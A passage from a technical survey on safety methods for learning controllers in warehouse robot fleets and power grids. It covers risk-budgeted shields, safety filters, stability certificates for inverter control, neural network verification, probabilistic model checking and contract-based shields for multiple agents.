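They then describe several compromises. An *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in the situations that did not arise. It never interferes with a safe agent but may let an unsafe one through. A *pessimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have acted as unsafely as possible in those situations, so it guarantees the limit but blocks many actions. A *saturated* shield also guarantees the limit, and making it any more permissive would break that guarantee. In the example, it might always allow hurrying in A and never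 in B.

Heck and colleagues build shields that come close to this last kind. The shields go through a record of the agent's choices and allow each one only if the total risk stays within the limit. The team tested the shields on four simulated tasks. The table shows a drone-delivery task with a 20% limit and an agent that ignores safety.

| Shield | Chance of a violation | Share of actions allowed |
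|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Older heuristic, which limits the risk each action adds | 24.0% | 100% |
| Original shield, with a limit of zero | 0% | 20.7% |
| New shield, built from recorded choices | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| New shield, built while the agent runs | 16.0% | 53.8% |

The older heuristic made no difference, while the new shields stayed within the limit and allowed far more actions than the original shield. The benefit depends on the agent. When the agent chose at random in the same task, the shield built from recorded choices allowed no more actions than the original. The original shield is still the better choice where the hazard is a collision with a person and zero risk is achievable in the model.

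Heck and colleagues prove that a shield built while the agent runs can let unsafe behaviour through if it is updated at every step, so it must be updated only between episodes. A warehouse fleet may run without a break, so its engineers would have to decide where one episode ends and the next begins.

### When the probabilities are unknown

All of Heck and colleagues' guarantees require exact probabilities. The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues needs only a range calculated from data, and uses the worst value within it. It also avoids the conflict between the two aisles, because the agent has to state in advance how it will divide its risk budget. An agent with a budget of 1% could assign 2% to aisle A and nothing to aisle B, which averages 1% if the robot visits both equally often. The shield would then allow it to hurry only in A. If the data showed only that 40% to 60%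 of trips go to A, the worst case would be 0.6 × 2% = 1.2%, which is above the budget, so the shield would reject the plan.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits meets the limit, provided the true probabilities lie within the calculated ranges. They also prove that, under further conditions, some permitted policy earns almost as much reward as the best safe one, and that the gap shrinks as the ranges narrow. In their experiments, the ranges contained all the true probabilities with 95% confidence, so there was up to a 5% chance that the guarantee did not apply.

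No amount of data can prove that an event never happens. Engineers therefore have to supply a list of possible events or assume a minimum probability for anything that can occur. If they assume a minimum of 1%, the shield may miss an event that happens once in 10,000 trips. With too little data, the ranges were so wide that the researchers could not build a shield, but this failure is at least easy to notice. They measured safety on only 15 episodes for each of three training runs, so the main evidence for the method is its proofs.

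Brorholt and colleagues recompute their shield as the agent learns, usually every 1,000 episodes. Early on, a cautious shield treats an untried action much like a dangerous one, so the agent may never collect the data showing that the action is safe. To prevent this, their algorithm ignores the shield and acts at random on 5% of steps. Unshielded random actions are acceptable in a simulator, but not for a real robot working beside a packing station.

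### What every check assumes

Every runtime check depends on a correct model, correct information about the current state, at least one safe action, and enough time to compute an answer. Some failures of these assumptions are much easier to notice than others.

| Assumption | Failure in a warehouse | Failure on a grid | What engineers would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is correct | A wet floor halves the braking force, so the robot needs 2.4 metres to stop instead of 1.4 | Power flows differ from the simulation | Results keep differing from predictions |
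| The state is correct | The sensors miss a worker | The model shows a disconnected line as in service | Possibly nothing until the harm occurs |
| A safe action exists | A robot is already too close to stop | Lines stay overloaded whichever switch the agent uses | Many blocked actions and no improvement |
| The answer arrives in time | The robot keeps moving on an old command | The step ends before the simulations do | Missed deadlines |

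A wrong state estimate is the most dangerous of these failures, because the check may approve every action as if nothing were wrong. Shields that work from beliefs reduce this risk but still need a model of what the sensors can miss. Software can detect the other failures, for example by comparing each prediction with what happened and switching to the fallback when the differences grow.

Computing time becomes a problem as fleets grow. A joint filter has to consider every pair of robots, and the number of pairs rises from 190 for 20 robots to 4,950 for 100. Gadipudi and colleagues' filter took 16.9 milliseconds for 20 robots, about a third of the time available for each decision. The filter might never return an answer, so each robot needs a fallback that starts automatically when the deadline passes.

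The fallback also has to be possible from whatever state the system is in. If a robot's fallback is to brake, the shield should allow an action only if the robot will still have room to brake afterwards. On a grid, a redispatch plan can serve as the fallback only while the generators have time to respond.

### Caution and dependence

A check that blocks too many actions can make the agent useless. In one of Brorholt and colleagues' tasks, an agent collects rewards near a hazard that pulls it in. Extending the shield's lookahead from 6 steps to 200 reduced unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but also cut the average reward from 24.61 to 1.24. Excessive caution can eventually reduce safety too, because warehouse staff who see robots stopping all day for no visible reason may press for looser limits.

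In principle, checking actions need not reduce performance more than safety itself requires. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent trained and used with the same filter can do as well in the long run as the best safe policy. The theorem requires a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action could take the system to a state from which safety is no longer certain. Engineers can rarely calculate exactly where those states begin, so they have to stop the agent somewhat earlier. The result is still a reason to try to make the filter more precise before accepting a loss of performance as inevitable.

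The theorem also holds only while the filter stays on. Gadipudi and colleagues trained an agent with a common algorithm and a filter, then removed the filter, and the agent collided in 98% of episodes. During training, the agent could propose driving straight at an obstacle, and the filter would steer it away, but the agent would still collect its reward as if the proposal had been good. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that agents may grow dependent on a filter. Penalising the agent for each blocked proposal should help, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that unsafe actions may remain in the final policy, so the filter has to stay active.

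If a filter is added only after training, the agent may keep trying a blocked action, so that a robot edges forward and stops without getting anywhere. In *FAITH* (2026), a study of learned safety filters, agents trained without the filter earned less reward because they had not adapted to it.

Gadipudi and colleagues tried to train agents that no longer need the filter. The agents learn from the movements the robots made after filtering and also copy the filter's outputs in artificial near-collisions. The versions that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 simulated test episodes, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.17% per episode. Some versions that observed the whole scene collided in up to 8.3% of episodes. An agent trained this way would be a useful backup if the filter failed, but it would not justify removing the filter near people. If the filter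 fails, the robot should stop as soon as it safely can.

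## Proving properties of the trained controller

A runtime check covers one action at a time. Engineers can also try to prove a property of the whole policy before they install it, for example that it always brings the voltage back within limits. Such a proof, called a *certificate*, covers every situation in the model, including those that never came up in training. Engineers can build the property into the policy's structure before training, or train the policy without that constraint and analyse the result.

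### Stability by construction

Voltage control on local distribution grids is the best-developed case. Solar panels and batteries connect to these grids through *inverters*, electronic converters that can quickly supply or absorb reactive power. Each inverter can measure and correct the voltage locally, but its correction also changes the voltage at neighbouring inverters, which then respond. If the inverters are badly tuned, these responses can keep the voltage swinging. The grid is *stable* if voltages return to the permitted range after any disturbance.

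The usual tool for proving stability is a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns a number V to each state of the system. V is zero at the state where engineers want the system to settle, positive everywhere else, and falls over time. The energy of a ball rolling in a bowl with friction behaves this way, so the ball ends up at the bottom whatever path it takes. If engineers can find such a function for a controller, then under mild conditions the system must settle, and they don't have to simulate every disturbance.

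The voltage proofs use the model

v = Xq + v_env,

where v lists the voltages, q lists the reactive power from each inverter, and v_env is the part of the voltage that the inverters cannot influence. The matrix X describes how reactive power at one junction affects the voltage at every other. At each step, inverter i changes its reactive power by ΔT · u_i(v_i), where ΔT is the time between steps and u_i is the learned policy. The policy does nothing while the voltage is within the permitted range.

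Shi, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control*, considered inverters that adjust continuously. They proved that voltages return to the permitted range from any starting point if, outside that range, every u_i strictly decreases as the voltage rises and has no upper or lower limit. Such a response is *monotone*: a higher voltage always makes the inverter absorb more. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control*, extended the result to inverters that adjust in steps. Their condition is

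−(2/ΔT) X⁻¹ ≺ ∂u/∂v ≺ 0,

where ≺ is the matrix version of "less than". For a single junction, it means that the slope of u must be negative but no steeper than 2/(ΔT·X). Their Lyapunov function is V = (v′ − v)ᵀ X⁻¹ (v′ − v), where v′ is the voltage at the next step, so V measures how far the voltage is about to move.

Suppose a junction's voltage may deviate from nominal by 5% and is now 9% above it, so the excess is 4 points. An inverter that corrects half the excess at each step brings the deviation to 7%, 6% and then 5.5%. The steps shrink from 2 points to 1 to 0.5, and V shrinks with them. If the response is ten times as steep, the first correction is 20 points and the voltage drops to 11% below nominal. That is 6 points beyond the lower limit, so the next correction is 30 points and the voltage rises to 19% above nominal. The theorem allows corrections of up to twice the excess. This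 is slightly stricter than necessary here, because a correction of 2.5 times the excess would bring the voltage to 1% below nominal, where it needs no further correction.

Since the condition is about the shape of a curve, designers can build most of it into the neural network. The network consists of *ReLU* units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. The response to an excess voltage x is a sum of terms w · ReLU(x − d), with a different weight w and threshold d for each unit. Each unit switches on when x passes its threshold, and the slope at any point is the total weight of the units that are on. With weights of 2 and −1, the slope is first 2 and then 1, so the curve keeps rising. Weights of 2 and −3 would make it turn down. To exclude such weights, training adjusts the slopes, keeps them positive, and derives the weights from them. A badly trained network may respond too weakly or waste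 reactive power, but its response curve cannot turn down.

The limit on steepness is not built in. Inverters typically adjust thousands of times a second, which makes ΔT so small that the limit rarely matters. Feng and colleagues used one-second steps in their experiments, so they checked separately whether the trained policies stayed within the limit.

They trained policies with DDPG, a common algorithm for continuous actions, with and without the monotone design, and compared both with the best linear controller. They simulated 500 disturbances on each grid.

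| Test grid | Steps to recover, linear | Steps, monotone | Steps, unrestricted | Disturbances from which the unrestricted policy did not recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 junctions, one phase | 5.3 | 4.5 | 6.6 | About 4% |
| 123 junctions, one phase | 41.3 | 32.4 | 73.9 | About 63% |
| 13 junctions, three phases | 19.8 | 14.6 | 73.3 | 66% |
| 123 junctions, three phases | 18.2 | 12.7 | 59.8 | 57% |

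The monotone policy recovered every time, but the restriction may slow recovery. On the last grid, the unrestricted policy needed only 6.1 steps when it recovered, although those may have been the easier cases.

### What the voltage theorem leaves out

The theorem covers only junctions that have a controller. The voltage may climb further before it falls, and the theorem doesn't limit how long the fall takes. In the Iberian blackout, relays disconnected plants within seconds of one another, so a controller that takes 32 one-second steps to recover would have been too late. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) limits how steep each controller may be to obtain a stronger property, *exponential stability*, in which the deviation shrinks at a guaranteed rate. According to Feng and colleagues, however, this result holds only near the operating point.

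The original theorem also assumes a smooth response and unlimited reactive power. ReLU networks have kinks, and every inverter has a maximum output. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, describe later work that removes both assumptions, and they extend it to inverters that share measurements. Let φ_i(v) be the reactive power that inverter i aims for. The controllers now only have to be monotone as a group:

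Σ_i (φ_i(v) − φ_i(v′)) (v_i − v′_i) ≤ 0 for any two sets of voltages v and v′.

An inverter may therefore respond to a neighbour's reading in a way that is wrong for its own voltage, provided the others outweigh the effect. At each step, every inverter moves a fraction ε of the way to its target. The proof requires ε to be below both 1 and 2/(1 + L²‖X‖²), where L measures how steep the controllers are and ‖X‖ how strongly reactive power affects voltage. If L‖X‖ is 3, for example, ε must be below 0.2.

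Yuan and colleagues prove that the voltages settle at a single point. But when reactive power is limited and the inverters are already at full output, that point may lie outside the permitted range, leaving the grid stable at an unacceptable voltage.

### Frequency control

A similar idea works for frequency, which falls when consumption exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds consumption. Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, model each junction as a rotating mass:

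M_i dω_i/dt = p_i − D_i ω_i − u_i(ω_i) − Σ_j B_ij sin(θ_i − θ_j).

Here ω_i is the deviation from normal frequency, M_i is inertia, D_i is natural damping and p_i is the net power fed in at the junction. The sum is the power flowing out to neighbouring junctions, which depends on differences in voltage angle θ. The learned policy u_i reduces an inverter's output when the frequency is high and raises it when the frequency is low. If u_i increases with ω_i, it acts like extra friction. The Lyapunov function resembles mechanical energy, with one term for speed and one for angle, plus a small correction.

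Cui and colleagues prove that with monotone controllers the frequency returns to balance exponentially fast, as long as connected junctions differ in angle by less than 90 degrees. The result does not depend on the generators' inertia or the layout of the lines, so it would still hold after a topology action, provided the new layout keeps the grid connected and can carry the power. They state that recovery is certain from any starting point within the 90-degree range, but their argument shows only that V falls while the angles stay in that range, and a large enough disturbance could push them out of it.

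The proof also assumes constant voltages, lines without losses and a simple model of each generator. The simulations used more detailed generator models on a grid with 39 junctions. The monotone controller's average penalty, which combines frequency deviation and control effort, was about 11% lower than the best linear controller's. An unrestricted network also appeared to train successfully, since its penalty levelled off, but it caused large oscillations when the researchers ran it. Training had sampled only a finite number of disturbances and had missed the ones that led to these oscillations.

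Few control problems have such a convenient structure. For general nonlinear systems, *Stability-constrained Learning*, an overview of this line of work, suggests adding the stability condition as a training constraint. Training may not satisfy the constraint everywhere, so someone has to check the finished network.

### Bounds on a neural network's output

*Neural network verification* checks whether a network's output has some property for every input in a given range. A verifier calculates limits that the output cannot exceed for any input in that range. Testing a million inputs would not prove the property, because the range contains infinitely many.

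Take a network with two ReLU units that sets a robot's speed from its distance x to the nearest obstacle, in metres:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), speed = h₁ − h₂.

Up to 1 metre, the speed equals the distance. Beyond that, it stays at 1 metre per second. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the speed never exceeds 1 for any x from 0 to 3. The simplest method carries an interval through each layer:

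1. h₁ lies between 0 and 3.
2. h₂ lies between 0 and 2.
3. The speed lies between 0 − 2 = −2 and 3 − 0 = 3.

These bounds are correct but useless, since the true range is 0 to 1. The upper bound combines h₁ = 3, which happens only at x = 3, with h₂ = 0, which happens only when x is at most 1. Interval arithmetic ignores that both units receive the same x. In a deep network, this error grows from layer to layer.

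Splitting the input range into pieces gives a tighter bound. For inputs between 0 and 1, h₂ is always 0, so the speed is at most 1. Between 1 and 3, a piece of width d gives an upper bound of 1 + d, so proving a limit of 1.1 takes 20 pieces. A controller with ten inputs, each split into 20 pieces, would need about 10 trillion combinations.

A better method tracks formulas as well as numbers. For x between 1 and 3, both units are on, so h₁ = x, h₂ = x − 1 and the speed is x − (x − 1) = 1 exactly. The verifier needs two cases, one on each side of the point where h₂ switches on. Large networks are hard to verify because n units that might be either on or off can produce up to 2^n cases. Current tools replace each uncertain unit with straight-line upper and lower bounds, and split it into two cases only if the resulting bounds are too loose.

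### What current tools can verify

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the 2026 results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108, although its developers had AI write the program ("vibe coding").

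The size of a network says little about how hard it is to verify. One benchmark uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its problems let only a single pixel vary. On six much smaller image classifiers, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each. The width of the input range matters at least as much, and several benchmarks close to grids and mobile robots show how narrow that range, or how small the system, still has to be:

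- *Power flow.* A network predicts generator settings from demand. The tools check how badly its answers could violate the power balance or the limits on lines, generators and voltage when demand varies around a known case.
- *Indoor robot vision.* A network has to recognise the same object after the camera moves by amounts such as 0.01 millimetres. A robot travelling at 2 metres per second covers that distance in 5 millionths of a second.
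- *Control certificates.* A network and a model of the system together have to satisfy safety conditions across the whole state space. The nine tasks have between two and six state variables.
- *Flight stability.* A learned controller has to stabilise a simplified quadrotor drone. A second neural network approximates the drone's physics, so the proof covers that approximation.

The last two benchmarks include the system's response. In the power-flow and vision benchmarks, a proof covers only a single output of the network, not what happens over a sequence of decisions.

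Research on power grids faces the same barrier. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) uses bounds on worst-case violations during training because exact methods are too slow to use there. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (2025) applies verification to a problem closer to topology control. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) proves that its learned stability functions are valid on small grids but only tests them on medium-sized ones, where it calls a guarantee "almost assured". That may be a reasonable expectation, but a grid company should not accept it as a proof.

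Verifiers make mistakes. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such failure, NeuralSAT had 94, an unfinished newcomer had 955, and Vibecheck had none. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but the installed network rounds every calculation, so a property that barely holds in exact arithmetic may fail on the robot's computer. Running two unrelated tools and requiring properties to hold by a small margin would do much to address these problems. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to output proofs that other software can check.

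### Model checking a policy

A robot that never exceeds its speed limit may still collide with something after an unlucky series of events. *Probabilistic model checking* calculates how likely that is. It starts from a finite Markov decision process. Fixing the policy removes the choice of actions and leaves only chance, which turns the model into a *Markov chain*. The software then calculates the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

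Suppose a robot enters a narrow aisle. It delivers its load in 59.9% of attempts, backs out and tries again in 40%, and collides with something in 0.1%. Let p be the probability that a delivery ends in a collision. Then

p = 0.001 + 0.4p, so p = 0.001 / 0.6 ≈ 0.17%.

This policy would fail a limit of 0.15% per delivery, even though each attempt carries a risk of only 0.1%. The equation accounts for every possible number of retries, whereas simulation could only sample them. A real model has one such equation for each state, and the model checker solves them together.

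*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) connects learned policies to Storm, a widely used model checker. The software queries the neural network for its action in each state while Storm builds the Markov chain. An engineer can then check whether, for instance, the probability of reaching an unsafe state is below 0.1, an example from *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025). The network's internal complexity hardly matters, because the checker needs only its outputs. If the policy chooses at random, as in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024), the checker must account for every action the policy might take, which usually means more states.

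The number of states is the main obstacle, as it is for shields. If engineers round the loading of each line to one of ten levels, a grid with 20 lines has 10^20 combinations. Storing one byte for each would take 100 million terabytes. Many combinations are physically impossible, and Storm can analyze only the states relevant to the question, but adding generators, demand and switch positions multiplies the number again.

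Coarser rounding reduces the number of states but weakens the proof. A policy may take no action at ρ = 0.94 and open a line at ρ = 0.96, while the model treats both as 0.95. Network verification could help by proving that the policy chooses the same action throughout each rounded range.

### Comparing the certificates

| Method | What it proves | Model | Scale | What would void it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
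| Monotone voltage control | Voltages at controlled junctions eventually return to the permitted range | Linear grid model with unlimited reactive power | Theorem for any size; simulations with up to 123 junctions | Inverters reach their limits, respond too slowly or disconnect |
| Monotone frequency control | Frequency returns to balance | Lines without losses, constant voltages, simple generators | Theorem for any size; simulations with 39 junctions | Voltages change sharply, or angle differences reach 90 degrees |
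| Network verification | Outputs stay within limits for every input in a range | The network itself, sometimes with a model of the system | Millions of parameters for tiny input changes; two to six state variables for whole control tasks | Retraining, inputs outside the range, different rounding |
| Probabilistic model checking | The probability of reaching an unsafe state is below a limit | Finite Markov chain | As many states as the computer can handle | Events missing from the model, wrong probabilities, retraining |

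The monotone designs need no new proof after retraining, provided the steepness limit still holds. Each of the other two certificates applies to only one set of weights, so a company that updates its agent every month has to repeat the analysis each time.

### What a proof about a simplified model is worth

A fair objection to these proofs is that real grids are not linear and real aisles have more than three possible outcomes. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that stability from any starting point in the linear model implies stability only near the operating point on the real, nonlinear grid, and they leave open how near. Blackouts happen far from normal operation, where the linear approximation is least accurate. The voltage theorem does not apply to transmission grids, and even if it did, it would not have covered the Iberian grid, because most of that grid's renewable plants did not respond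 to voltage.

Proofs are useful because they eliminate one kind of error completely within the model, and the benefit often extends beyond it. Feng and colleagues proved their result for a linear model, then tested their monotone policy on the full nonlinear equations. It recovered from all 2,000 disturbances across the four grids, while the unrestricted policy failed in more than half of the disturbances on three of the grids. These tests can't establish how the policy would behave on a real grid, but they are strong evidence that the proof excludes failures that ordinary training leaves in.

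A proof also gives engineers a list of assumptions to check. On the one-phase grid with 13 junctions, the steepness condition holds if inverters adjust more often than 0.82 times a second, a rate that is easy to measure. A control room can monitor how much reactive power the inverters have left, and treat the certificate as suspended when the reserve runs out. In the aisle, the calculated risk is based on robots backing out of 40% of attempts. If they actually back out of 60%, the risk per delivery rises from 0.17% to 0.25%, and the company can learn this from the logs within a day, without waiting for a collision. The assumed collision rate of 0.1% per attempt is much harder to confirm and needs statistical testing.

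The objection therefore justifies rejecting the label "provably safe" when it comes without a model and a list of assumptions, but it doesn't justify doing without proofs, particularly for inverters, where the monotone design has little downside and beat the best linear controller on every test grid. None of these methods can yet certify the whole controller for a topology agent on a grid with 118 substations, or for an agent that directs hundreds of robots. Engineers can still verify smaller parts, such as the rule that limits a robot's speed near people.

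## Coordinating many robots and many grid controllers

A shield or certificate for one agent depends on a model of its surroundings. If those surroundings include other learning agents, the model can go out of date whenever one of them changes its policy.

Suppose two robots must each choose between the short aisle and the main corridor. A robot gets a reward of 7.29 if it is alone in the aisle, 4.30 if both robots enter the aisle, and 5.90 whenever it takes the corridor. Early in training, each robot tries the aisle on 20% of trips, so the other estimates the aisle's value at 0.8 × 7.29 + 0.2 × 4.30 = 6.69. Both therefore switch to the aisle, block each other and get 4.30. Both then move to the corridor, which makes the empty aisle the better choice again. Each robot responds correctly to what the other did before, yet they may never settle on the best arrangement, with one robot on each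 route.

Researchers call such a problem *non-stationary*. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of simulated power-system tasks, includes an electricity market with the same difficulty, because when one company learns to bid better, every other bidder faces a different problem.

Safety can also depend on cooperation. A robot can safely enter a single-lane aisle only if the robot at the far end stays out, so judging the move requires looking at both robots.

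### Where the decisions are made

Under *central control*, one computer receives data from every robot or line and chooses actions for all of them. Symbotic, an American warehouse automation company, runs its fleets this way. *The Bottleneck for Dense Storage Isn’t Robot Performance. It’s the Traffic*, by its chief technology officer, Kuffner, describes large sites with more than 1,500 robots, whose software replans about every five seconds on hundreds of processor cores. Central control suits a single company with a reliable network, and it allows one shield to check the joint action. Each robot still needs sensors and a protective stop, because a robot moving at 2 metres per second covers 10 metres between plans.

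In *central training with local execution*, software that sees the whole simulated system scores the agents' actions during training, but each agent's policy receives only what its own device will observe in use. After training, the agents can act without exchanging messages. This suits devices such as inverters, which may have to react before a message could arrive. Because the agents have adapted to one another, retraining one may make the others perform worse.

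In *fully local learning*, each agent learns from its own observations and reward. This may be the only option when the devices belong to competing companies that will not share data. *Fully Decentralized and Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Control on Networks* (Rogalski, 2026) lists three drawbacks of this approach: the amount of experience needed grows exponentially, no agent sees the whole system, and coordination is hard. Rogalski's method adds a safety check that reduces, but does not eliminate, the risk that the agents neglect part of the network.

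Local learning can also teach an agent to overreact. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* (2025) points out that an agent may need to act more strongly when its neighbours do nothing. Suppose two neighbouring junctions each have an inverter, and the voltage at both is 4 points too high. Each inverter, trained alone, learns to lower its own voltage by 4 points, which also lowers its neighbour's by 3. When both act, each voltage falls by 7 points and ends up 3 points too low.

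Where the network allows it, central control seems the safest choice, with local protection in case the connection fails.

### Learning which robot plans first

Zheng and colleagues, from MIT and Symbotic, add a small learned part to central control, an agent that sets the robots' priority order. For 100 robots there are about 10^158 possible orders, and a bad order can let robots at the entrance to an aisle trap those inside.

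The system repeats five steps:

1. It finds each robot's shortest path to its next goals, ignoring the other robots.
2. A neural network reads these paths and builds an order by picking robots one at a time. In the main tests it produced five candidate orders.
3. The planner tries each order, routing every robot around those already planned, and keeps the order that scores best. The score heavily penalises leaving robots without a route.
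4. If some robots still have no route, a repair procedure makes robots wait wherever they would otherwise collide.
5. The robots carry out the first five moves of the 20-move plan, and the system plans again.

The reward falls as each robot's remaining distance to its goals grows. It also falls by 1,000 for each robot that will stand still for the next five moves, and by another 1,000 for each robot without a route. Training for 120 robots took about four days on one graphics processor.

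Zheng and colleagues tested the system on two simulated floors. One resembles an Amazon fulfilment centre, with obstacles on 15.3% of the floor. The other resembles a Symbotic warehouse, with obstacles on 56.6% and narrow cross-aisles where traffic jams form. The table gives the average number of tasks each robot completed in 800 moves, over 16 test runs.

| Method | Amazon-style, 80 robots | 100 | 120 | Symbotic-style, 80 robots | 100 | 120 |
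|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned order | 31.8 | 28.8 | 25.6 | 18.4 | 15.4 | 11.3 |
| Random order | 30.9 | 25.9 | 21.7 | 16.5 | 11.4 | 8.2 |
| Longest trip first | 27.2 | 20.9 | 17.7 | 17.3 | 14.0 | 9.9 |
| WPPL, winner of a 2023 robot-routing competition | 29.7 | 26.6 | 23.6 | 16.3 | 13.7 | 10.1 |
| Priority-based search | 22.1 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 20.8 | 14.0 | 1.8 |
| PIBT, which plans one move at a time | 21.2 | 18.6 | 16.1 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 |

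Another method, conflict-based search, completed fewer than five tasks per robot in every setting. All methods had one second to compute each plan.

The reported 25% gain is an average, measured against random order. Individual gains ranged from 3%, with 80 robots on the Amazon-style floor, to 80%, with 120 robots on the Symbotic-style floor and only one candidate order per plan. MIT News' *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* presents the 25% as a gain over traditional algorithms as well, but the gain over WPPL was 7% to 13%. With 80 robots on the Symbotic-style floor, priority-based search outperformed the learned order by 13%. On that floor, the simple rule of planning the longest trips first also achieved much of the gain.

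A company can also choose how many robots to run. On the Symbotic-style floor, the learned system completed about 1,540 tasks with 100 robots but only about 1,360 with 120, because the extra robots got in the way. With the best fleet size and planning distance found for each method, the learned order completed 1,740 tasks, priority-based search 1,666 and random order 1,611. On the Amazon-style floor, the learned order led random order by 6%. A company that has already tuned its fleet can therefore more realistically expect a gain of 4% to 8% than 25%, though Zheng told MIT News that even 2% or 3% matters in a giant warehouse.

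The policy was trained with 120 robots but also worked with other fleet sizes and planning distances without retraining. It beat random order on four altered versions of the Symbotic-style floor, which had shorter aisles, longer aisles, swapped loading docks or alternating docks. It can't transfer to a floor of a different size, because the network learns a separate description of every location.

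In another test, the researchers let random ordering create a jam and switched to the learned policy at the 30th plan. About 15 plans later, the robots began completing more tasks again. Although the researchers had not trained the policy specifically to clear jams, it gave priority to robots deep inside the jam and made those near the exit back away from their goals to let the others out.

### What the planner guarantees

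A bad order reduces throughput but does not produce colliding routes. The planner and the repair procedure keep robots apart whatever the order, so even a random order was safe in the simulation.

On a crowded floor, the repair procedure acts in almost every plan. On the Symbotic-style floor with 120 robots, the chosen order left at least one robot without a route in 97% of plans, compared with 99% for random order. With 80 robots, the figures were 34% and 83%. Engineers should therefore test the repair code as thoroughly as the planner.

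The procedure guarantees that robots will not collide during the planned moves, but not that they will make progress. If four robots form a loop and each wants the next one's place, all four may wait indefinitely, which is a *deadlock*. In a *livelock*, robots keep moving without making progress. Zheng and colleagues rarely saw deadlocks in their tests, but one in a working warehouse could be expensive. According to MIT News, a company may have to shut a whole warehouse for hours to sort out congestion or a collision by hand. If staff have to walk among the robots to do so, the problem affects safety as well as throughput.

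The plan also assumes that all robots move from cell to cell at the same instant and are never late. It lets one robot enter a cell just as another leaves. If the robot in front starts late, the robot behind will hit it unless the rear robot's own sensors make it stop. The study leaves random delays to future work. MIT News describes the system as "still far away from real-world deployment".

Symbotic's production system sets priorities by deadlines, such as a truck's departure. The reward in the study doesn't include deadlines, so a policy trained on it might keep traffic moving while an urgent order waits. A company would have to add deadlines to the reward or set the priority of urgent robots before the agent ranks the rest.

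### Promises between agents

The planner can keep robots apart because it has access to all their routes. When each robot chooses its own actions, separate shields may be so restrictive that the robots get nothing done. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a minimal example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe. In a warehouse, 1 could mean entering a single-lane aisle from one end and 0 waiting.

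If each robot has a separate shield, that shield has to allow for anything the other robot might do. Robot 1's shield blocks it from entering because robot 2 might enter too, and robot 2's shield does the same. Only (0, 0) remains, so both robots wait forever. If the team gets the highest reward from (1, 0), where only robot 1 enters, the shields have removed the best choice even though it is safe.

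Suppose robot 2 promises always to choose 0. Robot 1's shield can then allow both actions.

| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Safe? | Separate shields | With robot 2's promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | Blocked | Allowed |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | Blocked | Blocked |
| 1 | 1 | No | Blocked | Blocked |

Adalat and colleagues call a set of such promises, one for each agent, a *contract*. A promise to wait forever would be of little use to robot 2, but their formal language can also express promises such as "wait until the aisle is clear".

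Each agent may rely on promises that the others can keep only if it keeps its own, so the method avoids circular reasoning by checking the whole contract at once. It works backwards from broken promises, much as a single-agent shield works backwards from collisions. It keeps only the states in which every agent has a permitted action and no combination of permitted actions leads outside this set of states. The contract passes if the system starts in one of these states and the promises together imply the safety rule. Adalat and colleagues prove that if the contract passes, agents that choose only permitted actions will never break the rule, even if they exchange no messages. The proof assumes that the finite model is accurate and that each agent can work out its own permitted actions from what it observes.

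The researchers tested the method on six simulated tasks, including RWARE, a widely used warehouse benchmark in which robots deliver requested shelves. The safety rule in RWARE was that an empty robot must not stay in the way of a robot carrying a requested shelf; it did not cover collisions. With two robots, no set of separate shields could enforce this rule, because whether the empty robot clears the way can depend on what the loaded robot does in the same step. The search examined 1,369 candidate contracts and certified 16. None of the 16 required more than the rule, so each robot only had to rely on the other to follow it.

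During training, the software tries the certified contracts in turn and favours those with the highest recent team reward, changing contracts only between episodes. On tasks where separate shields are possible, Adalat and colleagues report higher rewards with contracts than with separate shields. Separate shields are not possible on RWARE, so the main result there is that an enforceable contract exists. The experiments use few robots and the method requires listing every state, so it is still far from handling a fleet of hundreds.

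A contract also makes each robot's safety depend on the other robot. Robot 1 may enter the aisle because the contract requires robot 2 to stay out, so a fault in robot 2 can cause a crash. Separate shields that leave only (0, 0) are safe even if the other vehicle is a forklift with a careless driver. Contracts therefore suit machines whose software one company controls. Robots should not rely on them to avoid collisions with people, because a shield cannot control what people do.

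### Shields that remember

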